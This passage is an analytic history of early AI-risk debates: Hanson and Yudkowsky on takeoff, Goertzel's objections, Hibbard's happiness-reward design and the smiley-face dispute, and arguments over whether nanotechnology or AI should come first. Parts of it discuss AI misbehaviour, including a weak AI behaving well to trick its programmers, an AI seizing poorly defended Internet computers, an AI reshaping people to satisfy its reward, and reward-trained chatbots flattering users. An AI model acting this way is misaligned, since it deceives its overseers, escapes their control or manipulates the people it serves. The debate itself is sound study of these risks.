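However, he expected the whole economy to speed up rather than a single machine. He thought there was less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He understood Yudkowsky to put the chance at over 10 per cent.

#### The UberTool company

Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a business plan from a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep its main improvements secret and use each tool to improve the next, repeating the cycle with the better versions until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

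His best real example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, e-mail and video conferencing. The team had a long head start with the most powerful invention of the century and used its own tools to improve them, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

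Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart do much better. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone should fear that a small team of AIs would take over the world if nobody should have feared this of Engelbart's team.

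Simple arithmetic shows what the two men were disagreeing about. Suppose that a project's output is P and doubles every *a* months, while the rest of the world's output is W and doubles every *b* months. The project overtakes the rest of the world after

T = log₂(W/P) ÷ (1/a − 1/b) months

An AI project that starts with a millionth of the world's output and doubles every month would overtake the rest of the world in 20 months if the rest kept doubling about every fifteen years. It would need 40 months if its ideas leaked out and everybody else started to double every two months. If everybody doubled every month, it would never catch up, even though the world economy would be growing extremely fast. A fast takeoff therefore gives one project control only if it can keep most of the gains to itself.

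Hanson listed the conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Information leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products narrow the gap, while unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. He thought information had become much leakier over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry left far less inequality between competitors.

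Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added more conditions, including "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for further improvement. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't, since a better word processor helps an engineer without giving him a better brain.

#### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky argued, as he had in 1998, that past growth was a poor guide to an AI that could rewrite itself. The animals that evolution produces, such as cats, don't redesign evolution. Human progress has accelerated because each discovery helps with the next, but people still make discoveries with much the same brain as the first farmers. An AI with access to its own code could also change the mind that makes the discoveries.

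He could not turn this into a growth rate, and he admitted that before Hanson asked, it had never occurred to him that his view ought to yield numbers. He would make only "loose, qualitative" predictions, such as that progress should speed up if engineers think a million times faster. By contrast, he thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might merely shorten the economy's doubling time to something like seven years, because the basic arrangement would stay the same.

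Hanson replied that economists had tested their ideas about innovation on many cases, whereas Yudkowsky's own theory was untested. So Hanson tested it against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with things like cells, sex, writing and science. Neither the fossil record nor more recent history strongly supported this ranking. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, since scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier societies without transforming them.

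These are good objections to Yudkowsky's account of the past, but like Hanson's evidence in 1998, they are based on a world without self-improving machines. Hanson himself saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

#### What has happened since

AI developed in a way that neither man had planned for. They had discussed two routes, hand-written programs and emulations (uploaded brains), and Hanson thought emulations would probably come first. Instead, companies trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson had also agreed with most older AI researchers that success without emulation was many decades away, an estimate that now looks much too slow.

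His economic argument has held up better than his technical forecast. By 2026 several companies had systems of similar ability and often overtook one another within months. Techniques spread through publications, released models and employees who change jobs. Every developer also depends on outside suppliers and investors for chips, electricity and money. No project has developed its abilities in secret and then suddenly pulled ahead, as UberTool does.

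Yudkowsky can point out that only a handful of companies can afford the largest systems, and that the recursion Engelbart lacked has partly begun.

Nobody yet knows whether leaks would keep competitors close together in a real takeoff. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. The leader is about 19 per cent more capable if ability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A lag that looks harmless today could be decisive later, so the present balance between companies supports Hanson less than it first appears to.

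### Many AIs instead of one guardian

Some libertarian transhumanists, who believed in spontaneous order, also resisted the programme because a superintelligence acting on humanity's behalf looked to them like the ultimate central planner. They preferred a world of many AIs that trade with people, obey the law and keep one another in check. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* gave a crude version of this idea. He suggested making an AI for every person on Earth, so that if a few million turned out bad, "the other few billion can deal with them".

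Hanson made a more careful case in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He compared humans in a world of far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they need the locals to respect their property more than to love them or share their tastes. Hanson argued that if machines use the same law to keep peace among themselves as they use with humans, robbing the humans would put the machines' own property at risk.

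Trade could help too, even if machines are better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 chips or 100 meals, while a person can make one chip or one meal. The AI gives up ten chips for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person cooks a meal and sells it to the AI for five chips, both gain.

This example assumes that the person already has a kitchen and enough to live on. Five chips may not pay for food and land when AIs are bidding for the same land. An AI that could take the kitchen might also gain more by taking it than by buying meals. Trade therefore protects people only if the law does too, which requires that the machines have a reason to include people in it. Human societies have often respected property among their own members while taking it from outsiders.

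Yudkowsky's main reply was that there might be no society of equals to enforce any law. In his 2003 message, he rejected the assumption that everyone's AI would improve at roughly the same rate, with no "first" AI. In the 2008 debate, he suggested that one AI might take over the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs. Billions of well-behaved machines could not enforce the law if the first superintelligence prevented anyone from building them.

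A balance of power also needs AIs that differ from one another. If a billion people have assistants based on the same few models, a fault in one model will affect millions of assistants at once. The AIs in the commenter's police force might then have the same faults as the criminals they are supposed to stop.

The libertarians' distrust of whoever built the guardian was better founded. Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 that there was "nothing to fight over", since anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that fairly represented humanity, and anyone who didn't know would only be competing for the chance to destroy the world. He doubted that anyone who truly understood the art would use it for something "small and mean". But many brilliant people have served themselves or their governments, and a fair method is useless if the builder doesn't choose it. Technoprogressives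 shared this distrust but wanted democratic control instead of a market.

### Learning by building

Goertzel disputed the claim that an AI without a proof of safety would almost certainly kill everyone. He had been close to the Singularity Institute, which joined his company Novamente in 2008 in funding the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. He also took the title of the institute's director of research, though he directed only OpenCog there. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were telling him on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One wrote that going ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

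His answer that October, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). By the "Scary Idea" he meant the belief that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AI might wipe out humanity. But he had skimmed or read everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument that it probably would, so he put one together himself.

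The argument begins with the claim that a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he suspected that broad intelligence might bring some empathy with it. He was much more doubtful that human values are fragile, and that an AI with only roughly human values would therefore soon go badly wrong. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms.

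He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He had no strong opinion on whether an apparently friendly AI would turn out badly after a takeoff. He thought it would depend on features that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early systems.

These doubts count heavily against "highly likely". They count less against making safety a priority. Someone who gives a hard takeoff an even chance, and a bad outcome after it another even chance, arrives at

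0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent

That is far from certain doom, but few people would board an aeroplane on those terms.

#### Whether anyone could prove an AI safe

Goertzel also thought the institute was asking for something impossible. A mathematical proof about a program applies to a physical computer only if the assumptions about physics are right, and physicists sometimes revise those assumptions. No one could turn the everyday idea of safety into a goal exact enough to use in a proof, either. He believed that people learn values largely through experience and empathy, and that an AI would have to learn them by interacting with people, which offers no guarantees.

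Limited computing power was a further obstacle. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to be practical. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system able to run on real hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He also said GOLEM was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public.

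He planned to build simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, study their ethics along with their thinking, and use the results to develop a theory. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superintelligence, pause, or make an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. In the meantime, he worried more about nasty people misusing early AIs than about a hard takeoff. He also thought that delay would let people die of diseases advanced AI could cure, and he parodied his critics by accusing them of "killing my grandma".

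*Magical Categories*, which Yudkowsky had published two years earlier, contains the most serious objection to this plan. An AI that is too weak to get what it wants in any other way will please its programmers, whatever its real goal is. They can therefore learn little from its good behaviour about what it will do when it is strong. A reader of the post added that a weak AI might behave well to trick its programmers into thinking they had succeeded. Experiments with artificial toddlers could expose many faults, but they might miss the ones that appear only once an AI is powerful. Goertzel's best defence is that theory without experiments had produced no usable design.

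He also claimed that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil all rejected the Scary Idea. He was right about Hanson, but his claim about Bostrom is doubtful, since Bostrom had advised as early as 2003 that friendliness should be a superintelligence's top goal.

#### From OpenCog to beneficial general intelligence

The disagreement between Muehlhauser and Goertzel stayed friendly. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with beliefs they share, including that involuntary death is bad and that humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology.

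Goertzel became more critical of the politics of AI safety after Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In an article also titled *Superintelligence*, about the book and Yudkowsky's writings, Goertzel (2015) objected to the suggestion that governments might restrict advanced AI to a small set of approved researchers. He also questioned the view that an intelligent machine maximises a fixed reward. He preferred to think of intelligence as open-ended, with a mind's goals developing along with its understanding. If that is right, realistic AI development is unlikely to produce a superintelligent paperclip maker, even if one is logically possible.

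In 2017 Ben Goertzel helped found SingularityNET, a network on which many developers can offer AI services without one company controlling it. He now calls his aim "beneficial general intelligence", and gave the same name to a 2024 summit in Panama. When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Goertzel replied in an essay, "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong", that developers don't pick minds at random from all possible minds, and that an AI's values depend on how people build, teach and use it. He favoured open and decentralised development for that reason.

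This is a better argument than his 2010 hope that intelligence brings empathy, because it doesn't require every intelligent mind to be kind. It still doesn't resolve the problem that strong AIs may behave differently from weak ones. The large AI companies have carried out part of his old plan by building general systems and studying how they behave, but humanity has not stopped to choose the next step together, as he had hoped it would.

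### Happiness and smiling faces

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that people could make a superintelligence benevolent by training it to value human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*, he rejected Asimov's laws in favor of making the machine love people, because he could imagine a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws.

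His method used reinforcement learning. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into a more complex machine as its basic emotional values. Signs of happiness would reinforce its behaviour, and signs of unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, so that it would not pursue only immediate happiness.

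Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. If three people rate their happiness at 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and killing the unhappiest person raises it to 8.5. He therefore warned against simply maximising the average and suggested as a model the love of a mother, who values each child and gives most attention where it is most needed. He also wanted the machine to place no value on its own interests.

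#### The argument about regulation

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of failing to see how important the political process was to safe AI. He expected companies to build AIs that valued profits, and governments to build AIs that valued power, unless a strong public movement forced them not to. Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident.

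On 26 May 2003, Hibbard told the SL4 list that there were three possible policies: prohibit AI, regulate it, or leave it alone, as the institute and most of the list's members wished. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would make a good outcome more likely, and said that everyone he had previously asked had failed to do so.

Three days later, Hibbard proposed that any machine that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial value. He guessed that N might be 10^15. Chips could detect when somebody was combining them into a large cluster and stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Inspectors would join the design teams, and treaties would cover other countries.

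This was much more practical than the calls for "regulation" that Yudkowsky was used to hearing. The European Union's AI Act has since used a computing threshold too, though it counts the operations used to train a model rather than operations per second. The original threshold is now outdated because a single AI chip can exceed 10^15 low-precision operations per second.

Yudkowsky objected that the goal of happiness in Hibbard's proposed regulation could be satisfied by a drug he called "euphoride" or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the system would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard replied that any truly intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with such things as family life, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of giving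 her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The example doesn't help him much, because he presumably also loved his wife, while his regulation would have given the machine only one value to start with.

#### The smiley faces

In 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in a draft chapter he circulated for Bostrom's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted Hibbard's column and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He compared this scenario with a story about the US Army, which he told more fully in *Magical Categories*.

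In the story, researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly sorts another 100 photographs it has never seen, but when the Pentagon tries it, it does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and called it a parable.

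In *Re: Two draft papers*, on 5 June 2006, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had misread him. He said he had never proposed using the Army's kind of neural network, and that any machine able to take over the galaxy would easily recognise that a molecular smiley face was not a happy person. He also said Yudkowsky was criticising an old idea, since in 2004 Hibbard had replaced hard-wired recognition with a system that would keep learning what happiness was, guided by whether people agreed with it.

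Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had quoted Hibbard because the book's editors wanted named examples and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. He said the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from examples. He also rejected the idea that a superintelligence would notice and correct the mistake, arguing that nobody hands the AI its code to check because the AI "*is* the code."

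In a longer message on 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them the way someone wants. Even a simple program can tell a smiley face from a photograph of a person by their pixels, but the pixels don't show which one should count as a smile. An AI trained on labelled pictures of smiles, dogs, cats and boats could group its first molecular smiley face with the smiles or with everything else, and either choice would fit all its training.

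*Magical Categories* gives an idea of how many choices there are. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of dividing all those images into smiles and non-smiles is a different concept, which makes

2^(2^65,536)

possible concepts. If people label a million different images, the number of concepts that fit every label is still

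2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000)

The labels alone therefore cannot determine which concept people have in mind. The learning system must have a bias toward some concepts over others, and that bias may not match ours.

Hibbard answered that people face the same problem and still understand one another. They agree on most classifications, and almost all agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. An AI that was rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this too. In an earlier message, Hibbard had also asked for a fairer test, in which the machine counted dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing the miserable. Yudkowsky dismissed such refinements as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

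Hibbard (2006) made the complaint public in *Reply to AIRisk*. He wrote that Yudkowsky had assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human one, and accused him of preferring "drama over reason". *Magical Categories* was Yudkowsky's fullest response. Its most disturbing argument is that even an AI that had learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles might surgically fix people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies.

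#### Who misread whom

Hibbard had a fair complaint about the 2004 proposal. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between it and the earlier version, but he agreed to mention it in a footnote and link to Hibbard's reply.

Yudkowsky was right about the 2001 design, however. Hibbard had written that "relatively simple machines" would learn to recognise happiness and that designers would then hard-wire the result into a later machine. That machine might understand smiles perfectly and still pursue whatever the old, simple recogniser rewarded. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it would be highly intelligent but have a badly chosen goal. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* later discussed the dispute under the heading "The Smiley Tiling Berserker", but it nevertheless objects to the "strange definition" of intelligence behind such scenarios.

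The 2004 design is harder to dismiss, because its recogniser would improve along with the rest of the machine. Its weakness is that the machine uses people's reactions as evidence of their happiness but can also change those reactions. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and declared the smiley-face argument "moot". But an AI that modifies people this way is very close to one that gives them euphoride, which Yudkowsky had warned him about nine years earlier.

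Modern AI companies use a method much like Hibbard's. They train one model to predict which answers people will approve of, then use its scores to train another. The resulting systems can easily distinguish a smiley face from a happy person, which supports his confidence that machines could learn ordinary human concepts. They have also learned to seek approval in ways their makers didn't want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, which it blamed partly on training that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Flattery is much less drastic than rewiring people's brains, but it is a mild form of the error Hibbard admitted in 2012.

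Hibbard continued to see AI as a political problem. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he lists among his later writings a May 2023 article calling for AI on the Internet to be transparent. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected the article.

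## Nanotechnology first or AI first

Hanson, Goertzel and Hibbard disagreed with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI. But when he drew up his first plans, he was more afraid of molecular nanotechnology than of AI. Many transhumanists of the 1990s considered nanotechnology the most promising and most frightening technology on its way. Yudkowsky wanted to build AI quickly mainly because he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity if it came first.

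### Self-copying machines

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called his molecular building machines assemblers. A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. Placing a million atoms per second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to make one gram of diamond. Drexler's solution was to have assemblers build more assemblers.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, describes one with about a billion atoms that could copy itself in less than 15 minutes. Each copy would then copy itself, so the number would double every quarter of an hour. After ten hours there would be

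2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, listed the hopes for nanotechnology in his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). They included cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, the return of extinct species, and any product for no more than the price of wood. *Engines of Creation* had once calmed Joy, because he saw no point in staying up all night over problems that nanotechnology would solve anyway.

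The same arithmetic made nanotechnology frightening. The replicators in the survey's example need a bath of special chemicals to multiply, but a replicator that could feed on plants or soil would not have this limit. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People interested in nanotechnology called this "grey goo".

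A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms, and all living things together contain roughly 5.5 × 10^14 kilograms of carbon. Growing from the first mass to the second takes about 105 doublings, or 26 hours at 15 minutes each. Real replicators would be slower because they would use up nearby food, need energy and have to get rid of heat. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas studied the scenario in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, using "ecophagy" as a more formal name for grey goo.

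*Why the future needs Bill Joy* was written by a supporter of nanotechnology who recalled being depressed for months after reading Drexler, because grey goo seemed worse than overpopulation, pollution or nuclear war. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* brought the idea to a much wider public. University of Toronto Magazine describes the novel's swarms of tiny flying robots as infecting people and melting them.

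### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and that AI was the best way to create a greater-than-human mind. He wrote that life as we know it would end either when people blew themselves up or when they invented better minds, so the first task was to make sure that the better minds arrived in time.

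He feared war much more than grey goo. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that helped keep the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He expected powerful organisations to race for military uses, keep the technology from everyone else, and then blackmail or attack their rivals. He admitted that he found the exact course of events hard to picture and couldn't find an account of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage.

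Yudkowsky compared technologies by "CRNS time" ("current rate, no Singularity"), his guess at when each would arrive if nobody made a special effort and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. On that schedule AI would arrive ten years too late to precede nanotechnology, but he thought money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. He thought uploading was too far behind and too hard to accelerate.

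When Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, he gave 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon". The document adds that 2005 would be better. Under the plan, volunteers would develop an open-source AI design and a programming language called Flare. Companies would use early versions to find bugs and write software more cheaply, and the resulting industry would improve the design until a seed AI could take over. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years.

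He also planned for losing the race. People could prepare survival stations in space before nanotechnology arrived, so that part of humanity would be away from the danger. They could design a seed AI to run on the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, in the hope that speed would compensate for a poor design. If the race led to nuclear war, an "Australian Backup Initiative" would preserve knowledge about AI for the survivors.

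Most of the practical programme was obsolete within seven months. After the Singularity Institute's founding in July 2000, Yudkowsky decided that a small private team might build the seed AI without an industry or open-source code. But he still thought it was urgent to build AI before nanotechnology arrived.

The plan's greatest weakness was that it hardly treated AI as a danger. "I don't think we can afford to be picky," he wrote about the kind of Singularity people would get. He still largely expected a superintelligence to do what was right, so any superintelligence seemed better to him than a nanotechnological war. Without that expectation, building AI first might only mean that AI killed everyone instead of nanotechnology.

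### Bostrom's version

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) made a similar case while treating superintelligence as a danger in its own right. He ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Accidental grey goo came sixth, because engineers could do a good deal to prevent it. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, but thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

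He put misuse first because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to develop than a defence against it. There would probably be a dangerous period in which some people had the weapon and nobody had the defence. Rival states might also make the danger worse, since each would have strong reasons to build more weapons than the other and, in a crisis, to attack first.

Bostrom's argument for the order runs as follows:

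1. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever else they do.
2. A superintelligence that came first would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology.
3. Nanotechnology that came first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.
4. It is therefore better to get superintelligence first.

The second step depends on a superintelligence shortening the dangerous period, which it would do by accelerating all work on nanotechnology, including work on defences. Suppose this period would otherwise last ten years and carry a total 20 per cent chance of disaster, spread evenly. Humanity's chance of surviving each year is then 0.8^(1/10), or about 97.8 per cent. If a superintelligence cut the period to one year, the risk would fall to about 2.2 per cent.

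Those numbers are invented, and the assumption that every year is equally dangerous favours Bostrom's conclusion. The risk of war could rise just before a defence is ready, because a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to perfect one within months may attack while it still can. Superintelligence would also make the weapons arrive sooner. *Creating Friendly AI* assumed that an advanced AI would have its own nanotechnology. If AI came first, it would therefore control this dangerous technology, which would be better than humans controlling it only if the AI were benevolent.

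Bostrom allowed one main exception to the third step. If it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading people instead of building an AI, nanotechnology should perhaps come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

### How much haste the argument allows

Neither man worked out how much extra risk from AI would be worth accepting to beat nanotechnology. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology kills everyone, a the chance that AI does so if nobody hurries it, and h the chance that it does so if people hurry to finish it first. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is

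(1 − n) × (1 − a)

As an invented example, take a risk of 20 per cent from nanotechnology and 30 per cent from unhurried AI. The chance of survival is then

0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent

If AI comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology, humanity has to survive only AI. Its chance of survival is then 1 − h, which is better than 56 per cent only if h is below 44 per cent. Haste can therefore add up to 14 percentage points to AI's risk before it does more harm than good. In general, this limit is n × (1 − a), the chance that humanity would have survived AI but is killed by nanotechnology.

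The table changes one assumption of the example at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the example | Survival if nobody hurries AI | Hurried AI is worthwhile if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 56% | 44% |
| Nanotechnology's risk is 70% | 21% | 79% |
| Nanotechnology's risk is 5% | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| AI removes only half of nanotechnology's risk | 56% | 37.8% |
| Nanotechnology raises AI's risk to 50% | 40% | 60% |
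| Nanotechnology allows uploading, which cuts the risk from superintelligence to 10% | 72% | 28% |
| Nanotechnology has only a 10% chance of arriving before unhurried AI | 68.6% | 31.4% |

The 70 per cent case is close to what Yudkowsky believed when he wrote to the Extropians in March 1999. He gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of surviving, and he mostly feared nanotechnological war. At those odds, it would be worth hurrying to build even an AI that was more likely than not to kill everyone, which helps explain why he didn't want to be picky.

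Nanotechnology might increase the risk from AI by making computers so powerful that people could build an AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky's fallback design relied on this kind of brute-force computing. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told *Scientific American* that he expected engineers with mature nanotechnology to "churn out" artificial brains as fast as they liked. The Foresight Institute's news site also carried his remarks.

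In the uploading case, the threshold is 28 per cent, but AI developed without haste already carries a 30 per cent risk. AI first would therefore be the worse choice even if haste added no risk. Someone who trusts uploaded humans much more than programmed machines has good reason to reject the whole argument.

All but one of the cases assume that an AI that spares humanity will also protect it completely from nanotechnology. In the exception, AI removes half the risk. But an AI that faithfully served one government might spare humanity and still help that government start a nanotechnological war.

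### Relinquishment

Joy wanted neither technology to come first. In 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy had come to doubt that nanotechnology would work, but now thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years. He reread Drexler's chapters on the dangers and found the proposed safeguards naive.

Joy argued in Wired that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differed from nuclear weapons because a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories, and because the products of these technologies could copy themselves. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body.

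That left what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He thought inspectors could verify relinquishment, though this would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Scientists would also take an oath similar to the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules.

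The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret programme to develop the weapons it banned. Such weapons also had almost no commercial value, whereas companies, as Joy acknowledged, expected to make fortunes from the technologies on his list.

Kurzweil (2000) answered in *Promise and Peril* that these technologies would inevitably be developed and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Bostrom objected to bans more precisely, arguing that an imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on destructive replicators could end humanity.

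Bostrom still accepted compulsion. If a laboratory built a general assembler before anyone had a defence, he wanted states to restrict and monitor its use. If a country refused to join them and persuasion failed, he thought the others should be ready to use force against it, even before it had attacked anybody. His alternative to a permanent ban could therefore be just as coercive while the dangerous period lasted.

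In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed opposing any regulation of AI and evading it if opposition failed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

### The Foresight guidelines

The people most involved in nanotechnology preferred to make it safe. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards, and members of the Foresight Institute discussed regulation throughout the 1990s. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation held a three-day workshop on the subject in Monterey, California. Participants included Drexler, Christine Peterson and Greg Burch, who was also active on the Extropians list.

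The first principle in the June 2000 guidelines was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Bostrom mentioned that designers could meet such a requirement by making the machines dependent on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, keeping them in sealed containers, or ensuring that almost any mutation would stop them from working.

Jacobstein wrote in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* that the guidelines were meant to support active development of the field while minimising the risks. The Foresight Institute argued in a press release that research in democratic countries, with public oversight, was the safest course and would pre-empt secret work by undemocratic regimes.

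Such rules help prevent accidents, since honest engineers have every reason to follow them. They do little to stop terrorists or governments that want a weapon, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky both worried more about deliberate use. Critics also thought the guidelines were premature. Biologists could already do genetic engineering when they agreed on safety rules for it in 1975, but nobody in 2000 knew how to build a molecular replicator.

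### Choosing the order

The draft of *Creating Friendly AI* that Yudkowsky announced in April 2001 contained a chapter on policy. The table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign. The chapter compared progress in Friendly AI with progress in other technologies, computing power and non-Friendly AI. On this approach, the important thing was which of them got ahead.

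He had already suggested something like this on a small scale. *The Plan to Singularity* recommended speeding up uses of AI that would help people adapt, such as education, and avoiding those that would cause mass unemployment.

Bostrom presented an early version of his paper the same month at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto. He later thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for comments and acknowledged discussions with Joy. He gave the general policy its lasting name, "differential technological development", which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, he favoured vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors over research that would help make weapons.

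The policy can help even if a technology will eventually arrive anyway, because a delay of even a few years can be valuable if people use the time to build defences. Individual donors and researchers can also follow the policy through their choice of projects, without waiting for a treaty.

Differential technological development requires knowing which technologies are protective. A better understanding of viruses helps people make both vaccines and weapons. AI is an even harder case, because Bostrom listed superintelligence both as a technology to promote and as a way the world might end. Someone who gives more weight to the danger can accept the principle and conclude that AI should come later. Many people who now work on AI safety use the idea in this way, and want safety research to advance faster than the abilities of AI systems.

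### What became of the race

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology played down grey goo in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology*. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and could be "inherently safe". Small machines fixed inside a factory could make products, including parts for more factories, but could not move about or feed on natural materials. Foresight Institute's *Institute of Physics Publishes Article on Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) described the fear of grey goo as "overactive".

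Drexler argued that nobody needed to build runaway replicators, though he did not claim they were physically impossible. He and Phoenix considered military competition a greater problem. Their paper therefore did little to weaken the case for putting AI first. Yudkowsky had thought from the beginning that war was far more likely than grey goo, and Bostrom had ranked accidents five places below deliberate misuse.

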